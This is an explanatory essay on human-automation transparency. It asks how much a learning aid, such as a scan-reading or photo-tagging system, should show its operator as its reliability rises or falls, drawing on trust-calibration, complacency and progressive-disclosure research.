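# How much a learning system should show its operator as its accuracy changes

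## Transparency levels and systems that learn from use

In human factors research, which studies how people and equipment work together, *transparency* means what an automated system shows about its aims, reasoning, confidence and expected results. It is meant to help the operator, who works with the system and is responsible for the decision, tell good advice from bad. A pilot using an autopilot needs this help, as does a doctor using software that reads scans.

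Deciding how much to show the operator is harder when a system learns from use. A display that suits a mediocre system in its first month may not suit the same system a year later, when it makes a tenth as many mistakes. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, also raises a concern about training, since operators' understanding of how a system works will become outdated as the system changes.

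In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an aid that flags suspicious scans. A radiologist reviews every scan and accepts or overrules the aid, which learns from her corrections. It is right on 80% of scans in the first weeks and 98% after a year. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, the new images look slightly different, and the aid's accuracy drops to 90%. Its mistakes per thousand scans have gone from 200 to 20 and then up to 100. Although accuracy fell by only eight percentage points after the scanner was replaced, the radiologist now faces five times as many errors as she did the week before.

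Those percentages are the aid's *reliability*, the share of cases in which its advice is correct. This measure is crude, since it counts a missed tumour and a false flag each as one error. If only five scans in a hundred show anything suspicious, an aid that never flagged any would be 95% reliable but useless. Experimenters still often use the single figure. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose between uncrewed vehicles with help from an aid that was wrong on one trial in five.

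### What a system shows and how much of it

The *type* of transparency is the kind of information a display offers, such as a coloured patch over the part of the scan that triggered the flag, or a record of how often the aid was right last month. The *transparency level* is how much of this information the system shows at a given moment, and how prominently. The system might show the coloured patch prominently without being asked, show it only when the operator presses a button, or not show it at all. Information behind a button counts as a lower level than the same information on the main display, because the operator has to think of looking for it.

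The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which shows in real time what the system is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. Their committee expects people under time pressure to decide mostly from the real-time display, and explanations to improve their understanding for next time. A radiologist with a few minutes per scan could use both.

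The best-known scheme for sorting the types is the US Army Research Laboratory's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, presented in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It builds on a theory of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, grasps what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The model specifies what an intelligent system must show to support each step.

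SAT level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. FLEX-IT, a prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles, shows these on a map, where possible routes appear as dashed lines and a line turns solid once the operator confirms the plan. In the scan case, level 1 would be the flag and its position on the image.

SAT level 2 covers the system's reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Chen and colleagues describe one design that shows several vehicles as icons on a map. A larger icon means the vehicle would reach the target sooner, and the icon's opacity indicates how well the vehicle suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the system passed over the nearest vehicle can see at a glance that it lacks the right equipment. The coloured patch on the scan serves a similar purpose, but it shows the radiologist only where the aid found something,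 not why that mattered.

SAT level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, how likely success is and where it may go wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a scheduling aid that colour-coded the reliability of the information behind its advice: green for fully reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for degraded. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among people who used the aid without them. For a radiologist, the equivalent might be an estimate of the chance that a biopsy would confirm the finding, with a warning where the image quality is poor.

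A SAT level is a type of information, whereas a transparency level is an amount of information. Chen and colleagues call the SAT levels "simply different aspects" of transparency, although the numbers 1 to 3 suggest successive steps. They note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3), without level 2.

Experimenters nevertheless tend to add the SAT levels on top of one another and use the result as a scale of how much information a system shows. In the vehicle task of Tatasciore and colleagues, the low-transparency screen showed how the aid weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery, which corresponds roughly to SAT level 1. The high-transparency screen showed more information, but also new kinds of information: which vehicle the aid rated better on each count, the weather and other factors behind each score, and their projected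 effects.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment with a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through four displays in turn. The smallest showed level 1 information, the next added the main reason for the robot's actions, the third added its predictions, and the fullest added marks for uncertainty. Participants anticipated the robot's future state better with the display that added predictions than with either smaller display. Adding uncertainty marks did not improve this further, and workload did not differ between displays. Since each display kept everything from the one before, the experiment cannot show whether the predictions would have helped as much without the reasons. The results do suggest that the kind of information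 added can matter more than simply adding information.

### Trust and its failures

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Relying on the agent is a behaviour, which does not always match the attitude. For example, an operator may trust an aid but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

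*Calibrated trust* matches the system's reliability. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of the operator's trust against the system's capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They add finer measures that matter a good deal when accuracy changes. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a radiologist trusts a 90% accurate aid about as much as a 98% accurate one. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time. If it is low, she may still treat the aid as 98% accurate long after the new scanner has changed its accuracy.

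*Familiarity*, the amount of direct experience an operator has with a particular system, is separate from reliability. A radiologist who joins the hospital in the second year starts with an aid that is 98% accurate, but she has never seen it get a case right or wrong. Her colleague knows how the aid tends to behave, although some of that knowledge dates from when it was much less accurate.

Trusting automation too much or too little tends to affect how people use it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two resulting failures their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can mean failing to monitor the automation at all. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is the opposite failure. Lee and See's example is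 a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

Later experimenters needed outcomes they could count, and the narrower definitions of Tatasciore and colleagues suit the scan case better. They define *misuse* as accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and *disuse* as rejecting it when it is right. Chen and colleagues add a further possibility, in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. This can happen when the operator has to write a new plan, but not when the only choice is between "suspicious" and "not suspicious".

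The balance between misuse and disuse shifts as the aid improves. If the radiologist accepts every answer, she commits 200 misuses per thousand scans when the aid is 80% reliable and 20 when it is 98% reliable. If she instead overrules it on a hundred scans picked at random, she catches about 20 errors and rejects about 80 correct answers at 80% reliability, but catches about two errors and rejects about 98 correct answers at 98%. Overruling at random becomes a worse policy as the aid improves, and a useful display would have to help her overrule the aid on the scans it gets wrong.

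For the same reason, a display should not aim to raise trust. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. An operator who learns from the screen that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

### Three ways in which accuracy changes with use

The scan aid learns by retraining on the operator's corrections. Each time the radiologist overrules it, her verdict becomes a labelled example, and further training moves the model's outputs closer to her answers. The aid may barely improve for weeks, or overcorrect after a run of unusual cases, and it will learn her mistakes along with her expertise.

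*Stored memory and personal settings* don't change the underlying model. The system saves notes or standing instructions and adds the relevant ones to the next request. Any improvement is limited to one user or workplace, and the notes can become outdated.

*New versions from the developer* replace the model, or the software around it, for many users at once. The operator may have contributed nothing to the change. A new version can be better on average but worse at the one task she cares about, and her familiarity with the old version may then mislead her.

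The second and third of these clearly apply to today's language-model assistants. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, describes an assistant that can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as email. Users can correct or delete what it has stored. OpenAI also replaces the memory system itself, and its June 2026 account of how it evaluates the feature compares the versions of 2024, 2025 and 2026. One test is whether memory stays current. For example, a note that someone is planning a party for next Saturday is wrong by Sunday. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that the company put factual recall at 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. These are OpenAI's own measurements of how well the assistant recalls what users told it, and they are little evidence of whether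 its advice is right.

OpenAI retrains ChatGPT on users' corrections at most indirectly. On personal accounts, it may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. A correction might therefore change the user's own stored memory soon and play a small part in a later model that everybody receives. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. Professional users, who most resemble the operators in the human factors literature, are therefore the least likely to have their corrections reach the model. Other assistants may have different terms.

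The same help page describes a modest form of transparency about stored memory. A list of the past chats, files or saved notes that contributed to a response may appear under it, and a separate summary outlines what the assistant may use. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor and that the summary can omit details. In SAT terms, this is partial level 2 information, because it gives some of the reasons for an answer but no estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong.

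Accuracy can also fall while the system itself stays the same. The hospital's new scanner changes the images that the aid receives, so what the aid learned from a year of old images fits the new ones less well. The National Academies use the term *concept drift* for the problem of systems encountering contexts and situations for which they had no initial training, and they count it among the reasons transparency matters. Further corrections may eventually restore the aid's accuracy, but until then the radiologist is working with a less accurate tool and has had no update to alert them to the change.

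### Who sets the transparency level

With *fixed transparency*, the designer chooses a level that does not change afterwards. With *operator-set transparency*, which the research literature calls "adaptable", the operator changes the level. With *automatic transparency*, which the literature calls "adaptive", the system changes it by a rule or a model. The driving-simulator experiment in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?* illustrates the difference between adaptable and adaptive systems. One version of the car changed its steering response when the driver pressed a button, and another changed it automatically according to where the car was on the road.

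Either the operator or the system can likewise set how much information the display shows. Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose the low or the high display for each mission. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a model estimates the operator's trust and workload from how the person responds to the aid's advice, and the system raises or lowers transparency accordingly. The model includes workload because a fuller display gives the operator more to read. Some designers have proposed a much simpler automatic rule, under which the display shows less as reliability and familiarity grow. With either approach, a designer can also set a *minimum level* of transparency, below which neither the operator nor the system may go.

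In the hospital, a fixed display would look the same at 80%, 98% and 90% reliability. The radiologist would change an operator-set display when she saw a reason to. An automatic display would depend on what its rule measures, and nobody in the reading room sees the system's reliability directly. The truth about a scan may arrive weeks later, with a biopsy or a follow-up examination. A rule that counted the radiologist's corrections would react sooner, but only to errors she had noticed.

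## The case for showing less as the system improves

After a year, the scan aid is right 98% of the time and the radiologist is familiar with how it behaves. Each flag may still come with everything she saw in the first week, including the coloured patch, a confidence estimate and a record of last month's errors. Some designers would take most of that off the main screen. They propose a rule that lowers the transparency level as the system becomes more reliable and the operator more familiar with it.

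They limit the rule to work in which mistakes do little harm. A missed tumour does great harm, so a better example is a museum that uses software to suggest subject tags for its photographs. A cataloguer accepts or corrects each suggestion. The software learns from her corrections, and its accuracy rises as the scan aid's did, from 80% in the first weeks to 98% after a year. When a wrong tag gets through, someone searching for steam trains misses a photograph of one.

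### Why the level should fall

The argument starts from the premise that information helps operators rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An operator who sees only the advice has to learn by trial and error when to trust it. That is slow, the mistakes have consequences, and the operator may never learn how the system reaches its answers. Experiments on decision aids mostly support the premise. Tatasciore and colleagues found that people used their aid more accurately when it was more transparent, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar result.

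According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, explanations improve operators' understanding more reliably than their trust. This only slightly weakens the argument, because a good display should lower operators' trust when the system is bad.

An operator needs less of this help as a learning system improves. After a year the cataloguer sees a tenth as many wrong suggestions as in the first weeks, so there are far fewer errors for the information to help her catch. She also learns what mistakes the software tends to make. By then she might expect it to confuse trams with trains, and check any photograph with rails in it whether or not the screen gives a reason for the tag. This familiarity would reduce her need for information even if the software never improved.

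Information also takes attention to process. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes exhausted users who skipped long explanations and read only the first sentence, and experts who complained of systems that showed them thirty plots at once. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that users with too little information cannot detect errors, while those with too much run into the limits of working memory. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, found that some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance but that too much could reduce it.

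It is harder to say how large this burden is in practice. In the experiment with the robotic mule, people reported no more workload with the fullest display than with the smallest. An extra second or two per decision may be too little for a workload questionnaire to detect, but it adds up for someone who makes hundreds of decisions a day.

The designers conclude from these premises that, in low-consequence work, the system should show less as it improves. The cataloguer would at best ignore a detailed display in her second year, and at worst it would distract her from the photographs.

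The case for showing less depends on the operator's familiarity with the system as well as the system's reliability. Suppose a second cataloguer joins the museum when the software is already 98% accurate. Like the radiologist who joined the hospital in the second year, she has no experience of it. The designers would give her a high level of transparency so that she learns what the system can do faster than she would from experience alone. Her more experienced colleague could have a much sparser screen. The designers would also let the level change again if the system's performance shifted, so the museum would not have to keep showing less permanently.

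Advocates of showing less compare a familiar, reliable system to a good teammate. People who work well together coordinate largely without speaking, because each can predict what the others will do. A theatre nurse, for example, may hand over the next instrument before the surgeon asks for it. If a cataloguer and her tagging software work together this smoothly, a running explanation of every tag adds nothing.

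The comparison has limits, though. The nurse will speak up when something looks wrong, and the surgeon counts on that. Software with a sparse display also needs a way to warn its operator, and it can only warn about errors it can detect. Software can also change overnight when a developer replaces the model, which nurses usually don't.

The same designers think showing very little may never be appropriate where an error would be severe. A doctor may need to see the reasoning behind a recommendation even from a familiar tool that is nearly always right. The review of autonomous ships also proposes a framework that adjusts the detail, timing and form of explanations to the operational risk and the operator's state.

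The designers ran no experiment to test this proposal. They do not specify how reliable a system must be before it shows less, how to measure familiarity, how much information should remain, or whether the operator or the system should make the change. Their separate advice on what a learning system should show about its own learning, such as its likely pace and upper limit, could hold even if the system never showed less.

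### What the information is worth

A small calculation shows how the value of a display depends on reliability and on the cost of an error. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study. Let *p* be the system's reliability, so that 1 − *p* is the chance that a given suggestion is wrong. Let *d* be the share of errors that the information lets the operator catch, *L* the loss from each missed error, and *c* the cost of reading the information. The value of showing it for one decision is:

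V = (1 − p)dL − c

The formula assumes that the information never leads the operator to reject correct advice. It also counts only the errors she would have missed without the display.

For the cataloguer, *L*, *c* and V can be measured in seconds of work. Suppose that a wrong tag wastes 100 seconds of somebody's time later (*L* = 100), that the information lets her catch half of the errors (*d* = 0.5), and that it takes her two seconds to read (*c* = 2). At 80% reliability, one suggestion in five is wrong, so the display saves an average of 10 seconds per photograph for 2 seconds of reading, and V is +8. At 95%, V is only +0.5, and at 99% it is −1.5, so she would do better without the display.

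V is zero when 1 − *p* equals *c* divided by *dL*. Here that is 2/50, or 0.04, so the display stops being worth reading at 96% reliability. If an error wastes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, the break-even point rises to 99.96%. A missed tumour does far more harm than the loss of three hours' work, so its break-even point would be higher still. The same formula therefore gives both the rule and the exception for severe consequences.

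The formula also shows how much time the museum would lose by reacting late to a fall in accuracy. At 98% accuracy, removing the display saves the cataloguer one second per photograph. Suppose the museum then acquires a collection of Victorian glass negatives, and the software's accuracy drops to 90%. The display would now save three seconds per photograph, so if nobody restores it, one month at 90% cancels the savings of three months at 98%. A museum that cannot tell when accuracy has fallen therefore has a reason to keep the display past the break-even point.

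#### If the remaining errors are harder to catch

So far, *d* has stayed at one half however good the system becomes, which may overstate how much the display helps. Training tends to remove the mistakes that the cataloguer notices, because those are the ones she corrects. The remaining mistakes may look convincing even with the reasons on screen.

Suppose *d* falls in proportion to the error rate, from 0.5 at 80% reliability to 0.25 at 90% and 0.025 at 99%. The value of the display then falls with the square of the error rate, because there are fewer errors and the operator catches a smaller share of them.

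| Reliability | V if L = 100 and d stays at 0.5 | V if L = 100 and d falls | V if L = 10,000 and d stays at 0.5 | V if L = 10,000 and d falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +8 | +8 | +998 | +998 |
| 0.90 | +3 | +0.5 | +498 | +248 |
| 0.95 | +0.5 | −1.4 | +248 | +60.5 |
| 0.99 | −1.5 | −2.0 | +48 | +0.5 |
| Break-even point | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.9996 | 0.991 |

For the cataloguer, this strengthens the case for showing less, as the break-even point drops from 96% to about 91%. The effect on serious errors is more troubling. If each error loses 10,000 seconds, the average loss at 99.5% reliability is still 50 seconds per decision, and the display recovers less than one of them. Removing the display would save a little time but leave nearly all of the risk. An organisation in that position needs some safeguard other than a fuller display, such as a second person who checks independently.

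Operators might also catch fewer errors as a system improves because they stop looking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that high reliability can increase misuse. Researchers call the decline in checking "complacency". If the cataloguer reads the display for only one photograph in four, picked at random, its benefit and its downside both fall to a quarter, so V shrinks towards zero but the break-even point stays at 96%. A fall in the number of errors caught is therefore poor evidence for removing a display until someone has checked whether operators still read it.

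#### Averages and newcomers

A single reliability figure can also obscure cases where the display is well worth reading. Suppose the software makes 20 errors per thousand photographs, 11 of them among 100 damaged prints and 9 among 900 clear ones. With *d* back at 0.5, showing the information for every photograph loses 1,000 seconds per thousand photographs, while showing it only for the damaged prints gains 350 seconds. The museum can use this selective display only if it can recognise the difficult photographs in advance.

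The formula does not justify the high level of information that the designers recommend for the second cataloguer, a newcomer to a well-trained system. At 98% reliability, information that let her catch every error would save two seconds per photograph, which only just covers the time spent reading it. The justification has to come from disuse, which the formula leaves out. If she distrusts the software at first and overrules 5% of its correct suggestions, she replaces 49 good tags per thousand photographs, which takes 4,900 seconds at 100 seconds each. A record of the software's past accuracy that halved this loss would save 2,450 seconds for 2,000 seconds of reading, and she could stop reading it once she knew how good the software was.

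### Evidence for starting simple

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, suggest that new users may benefit from simple feedback at first, with detail later and on request. This gives reason to doubt the assumption, behind both the rule and the calculation, that detailed information helps a newcomer. It is nearly the opposite of showing a lot of detail at first and less later.

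The test system, the E-meter, estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up weights for the 600 words that best predicted mood in a set of earlier diary-like entries. Its accuracy was mediocre, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. It had two versions with the same underlying model. One showed only a gauge with the overall estimate. The other also coloured individual words as the user typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative.

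Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open questions, leaving 74. Each participant used both versions, and half started with the gauge alone. In each version, they wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Beforehand, they watched animations of both versions running on placeholder Latin text and predicted how accurate each would be. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average against 4.24 for the gauge alone.

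That advantage disappeared with use. When asked which version they would choose another time, 37 people picked the coloured words and 37 picked the plain gauge. Participants trusted the two versions about equally. Thirteen people said they preferred the gauge because the colours distracted them, but the workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

Some of the reasons for preferring the gauge should worry a designer. About a quarter of the people who chose it believed that it took the whole context of their writing into account, when it actually added up single words, just as the other version did. Meanwhile, people who saw the colours noticed mistakes. One participant had used "isolated" to express their most negative thought, and could not overlook that the system had marked the word as unimportant.

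To find out what was going wrong, Springer and Whittaker interviewed twelve students as they used the system. Six saw coloured words while they wrote. The other six saw only the gauge until they finished, then pressed a button to ask how the system had calculated the rating. The analysis covers ten interviews because two had no audio recording. Several students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most. Some objected that the system treated "I" as slightly negative, although other research links frequent use of the word to low mood. Others assumed the rating was a simple ratio of green words to red ones, and were confused when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones.

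The researchers concluded that a system should show very little at first and let the user ask for more. Interface designers had long used this technique, called *progressive disclosure*, to keep advanced controls out of a beginner's way. In the researchers' proposal, the E-meter would first show only the gauge. One press of a button would bring up a sentence on how the rating works, a second would show the few most influential words, and further presses would show the remaining words and details of the model. For a medical system, they suggested starting with a risk score and a short explanation, and ending with a tool that lets the user change a patient's details and see how the score changes.

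This is limited evidence against a high level for newcomers. An even split in preferences does not show that people did better with the gauge. Nobody had to accept or reject advice, so the experiment could not measure misuse or disuse, and Springer and Whittaker point out that errors had little consequence for their participants. In Lee and See's terms, a user who believes a word-counter understands context is overtrusting it. Some people liked the simple display partly because it hid errors that they had good reason to know about.

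### Who benefits from detail

The even split may have hidden two groups who reacted in opposite ways. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, assigned 41 people to use either the gauge alone or the gauge with coloured words. They measured the gap between the system's verdict and each person's own view of the writing, which they call *expectation violation*. People who used the gauge alone rated the system as much less accurate when this gap was large, but the relationship nearly disappeared among those who also saw the coloured words.

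In their statistical model, the coloured words lowered the accuracy rating by about 1.4 points among people who agreed exactly with the gauge. The colours made no difference when a person's own judgement differed from the gauge by about 1.3 points, and they raised the rating when the gap was larger. People who thought the gauge was wrong could at least see that the system was responding to the text, while those who thought it was right could now see that it had classed "not thrilled" as positive because of the word "thrilled".

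Springer and Whittaker describe this loss of confidence as a harm, but it could equally be useful to an operator. A system that reaches the right verdict by ignoring the word "not" will probably get the next text wrong, and an operator who has seen how it works has reason to be more careful. The experiment did not test what happened on the next text, so it cannot show whether people's lower ratings were an overreaction.

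If it was an overreaction, showing detail loses time that the calculation left out. Suppose the information leads the cataloguer to reject 1% of correct suggestions, losing 100 seconds each time. With *d* at 0.5, the break-even point then falls from 96% to about 94%. This loss grows as the system improves, because there are more correct suggestions to reject. The risk of unsettling people who are already satisfied is therefore a reason to show less detail to experienced operators of a good system, though not necessarily to beginners.

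A later experiment gave more support for showing beginners detail. In his doctoral dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable*, Springer (2019) had 53 people use the E-meter twice. It normally showed only the gauge, but it paused three times during each piece of writing to show the coloured words for as long as the person wanted to look. People spent by far the longest on the first viewing, and most said that it improved their understanding. Later viewings taught them less. People also looked longer when the gauge had disagreed with them, by up to 23% when the gap was largest.

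By the end, 52 of the 53 participants understood that the system rated individual words and combined the ratings. In the earlier interviews, only half of those who began with just the gauge had worked this out before they saw the coloured words. Springer recommends showing detail when someone starts using a system and again whenever it behaves unexpectedly. This is much closer to starting with a lot of detail and then reducing it than the advice to start simple would suggest.

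### Whether the two schedules conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from using different time scales. The rule of showing less applies over months, as a system improves and its operator gets to know it, while progressive disclosure mostly concerns the order in which information appears within a single encounter. A museum could do both. When the second cataloguer starts, the software could explain each tag in one sentence, then show which features of the photograph most influenced it, then show its record on similar photographs. It could show her all three steps for her first hundred photographs, and after that let her open them when she wished.

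Presenting detail in steps may also reduce the effort of reading it. In the experiment reported in *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people assessed a property recommendation tool after reading about its training data. They received either a summary or a detailed account, all at once or in stages. Those who read the detailed account in stages wrote the best critiques and reported a mental load similar to that of people who read only the summary. Detail delivered all at once did not consistently do better than the summary. This support is tentative because each version had only about eight readers, but it fits the interviews. Several students objected to a screen full of coloured words, while one who had pressed the button asked whether pressing it again would show more.

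In the calculation, cutting the reading time from two seconds to one would raise the cataloguer's break-even point from 96% to 98%. Better presentation could therefore delay when a museum should show less.

Designers can agree to stage what a system shows and still disagree about what a newcomer should learn about errors. Springer and Whittaker's simplified start would hide small mistakes while the user forms a rough idea of how the system works. Designers who favour a high level for newcomers want them to find out early how far they can rely on it. The choice depends on what the person will do with the output. Somebody who uses a mood gauge out of curiosity loses little by overrating it. A cataloguer who accepts tags because her first impression of the system was too favourable will let errors through, and a radiologist who made the same mistake could miss a tumour. Springer makes a similar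 distinction, suggesting that consumer applications might hide complexity but doctors may need a display that prompts them to question a prediction.

A study of automated driving suggests that telling people about a system's limits at the start need not put them off. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that malfunctions and requests to take over control temporarily lowered drivers' trust, and that transparent information given before the first drive could prevent this. Drivers who already know a system's limits have less reason to lose trust when they encounter one. An operator who is responsible for the decision should therefore get a short, honest account of likely errors at the start, even if the system shows its full reasoning only on request.

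None of the E-meter sessions lasted much more than an hour, and the model did not change during them. They show how beginners respond to detail, but not when an experienced operator of an improving system could do without it. They do suggest that people read explanations less without being told to, since Springer's participants spent less time on the coloured words as they learned how the system worked. If the cataloguer can skip an explanation at a glance, she may already be saving most of the attention that a lower level of detail would save her. She can also return to the explanation when a tag surprises her, as long as it is still easy to reach.

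## The case for keeping a high minimum level

An easily accessible explanation helps only if the cataloguer has a reason to open it, and a wrong tag gives her one only if the error is obvious. A plausible but false all-clear on a scan is a more serious case, because nothing prompts the radiologist to look for the information that might have changed her mind.

A high minimum level would keep the system's reasons and confidence on the main screen however reliable it became.

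### Rare errors are the hardest to catch

Suppose the radiologist reads 50 scans a day. When the aid is 80% reliable, it gives her ten wrong answers a day, so she gets plenty of practice at spotting them. At 98%, she sees one a day. If it ever reached 99.9%, she would see about one every four working weeks, among roughly a thousand correct answers.

People check badly under those conditions. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automation for their attention. Both experts and beginners became complacent, and simple practice did not fix this. The review also covers *automation bias*, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's wrong advice. This bias affected teams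 as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. A second radiologist may therefore be a weak safeguard if she sees the aid's answer before the scan.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why good automation can make the operator's job harder. It is mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls do the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be difficult. The operator must also watch the automation, and vigilance experiments suggest that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

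An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for months may lose her skills and be as clumsy as a beginner when she takes over. She will probably have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which the next generation would never acquire. The same could happen in radiology if new doctors learned to read scans with the aid's answer already on the screen.

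The person taking over also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge describes manual operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in without warning has no time for this. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it was too large to control.

Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies the SAT model, calls the general problem the *automation conundrum*. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) quotes her argument that adding automation and making it more reliable leaves operators less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over. She attributes this partly to complacency, excessive trust and boredom, which all get worse as the automation improves.

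If operators know less about the situation as the system improves, the screen arguably has to show them more. There is some evidence that this helps. Wickens and colleagues (2022), cited by the National Academies, reviewed 15 studies and found that transparency helped counter the poor performance of people who had lost track of what an automated system was doing.

The best reply comes from Bainbridge herself, who expects that operators will not watch a display of what the plant should be doing if a failure is very unlikely. A permanent explanation needs the same attention that a complacent operator has stopped giving. After a thousand correct answers, the radiologist may look at the coloured patch without noticing what it shows.

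Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, since a computer that can display the correct values can also check them. She suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand briefly each shift, or by practising on a simulator. A radiologist could similarly read some scans before seeing the aid's answer. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in normal work.

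Alarms don't fully answer the argument, though. Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system is not working. After the hospital replaces its scanner, the aid may report the same confidence as before and raise no alarm. This is a good reason to keep some information on the screen permanently, but perhaps only a little. A short notice that the new images differ from the aid's training images could be more useful than a full set of reasons for every flag.

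#### Whether early information has lasting benefits

A high minimum might also be unnecessary if operators remember what they learned from a fuller display. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues explored this in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021), using a computer model of human memory and decision-making that they had developed from an earlier experiment on 16 people. The simulated operators searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, they chose help from either an automated aid, which answered immediately but was right only 70% of the time, or a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds.

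The simulated operators had two clues to help them choose between the aid and the commander. The aid was wrong if its data were more than 24 hours old or if only one sensor had detected the target. Some operators saw one clue throughout, while others saw both in the first stage and only one in the second. Those who started with both made better use of the commander. When they chose him, the aid would have been wrong 65% to 74% of the time, depending on which clue remained, compared with just under half the time for those who only ever saw one. An improvement of about 20% remained when the researchers made the second stage three times as long.

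This suggests an operator could keep benefiting from a detailed display for some time after it is simplified. However, the simulated operators who lost a clue also used the automated aid more often overall, which could be dangerous if the aid's accuracy fell. The aid was wrong on three trials in ten throughout, so the simulation does not cover a long period in which errors become rare. Bainbridge says knowledge is harder to retrieve when people seldom use it, so the benefit might well fade over such a period. The result supports a high level of detail at the start more than it supports removing information permanently.

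### One costly error can justify reasons

Reliability is an average over many cases. Even if the aid is right on 99.9% of scans, the radiologist does not know whether it is right about the patient in front of her. The break-even calculation showed that an explanation can be worth reading even at very high reliability if an error would be severe enough.

Reasons are most useful when the operator and the system disagree. Suppose the radiologist sees nothing wrong with a scan the aid has flagged. With only a flag, she cannot tell whether to trust her own reading or the aid's. If the coloured patch covers a blood vessel she knows to be harmless, she can overrule the aid with some confidence. If it covers a corner she barely looked at, she should look again. Bainbridge makes a similar point about computer control. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she says, the computer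 should use methods the person can follow, at a pace they can keep up with, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its decisions to see how far she agrees with them.

The National Academies describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) that supports keeping a high minimum level. Participants decided whether to follow an intelligent agent's proposals. When the display added the agent's reasons to the basic information, the rate of correct acceptances rose by 11% and the rate of correct rejections by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct acceptances by another 2% and correct rejections by another 14%. If a single wrong proposal could be disastrous, the improvement in correct rejections matters most.

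The main objection to this argument is that reasons can also make bad advice more persuasive. The National Academies warn that explanations may lead people to rely too much on automation, and cite studies in which this happened even though the explanations added no meaningful information. A radiologist reassured by such an explanation could be worse off than one who saw only the flag.

Bainbridge doubts that people can check some systems at all. Organisations often install automation because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to check it. In that case, Bainbridge says, the operator has "an impossible task". She cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the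 computer added to their work.

The argument is also weaker when operators have little time. The National Academies describe a disagreement about systems that learn. Some researchers, including Endsley, want more information on the live display because operators' understanding will be out of date. Others, including Miller (2021), argue that people in demanding military work are too busy to evaluate a system while they use it, and should get the information in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. Bainbridge thinks only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop within seconds. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. Radiologists usually have minutes to decide, so this objection applies less to them than to pilots in an emergency.

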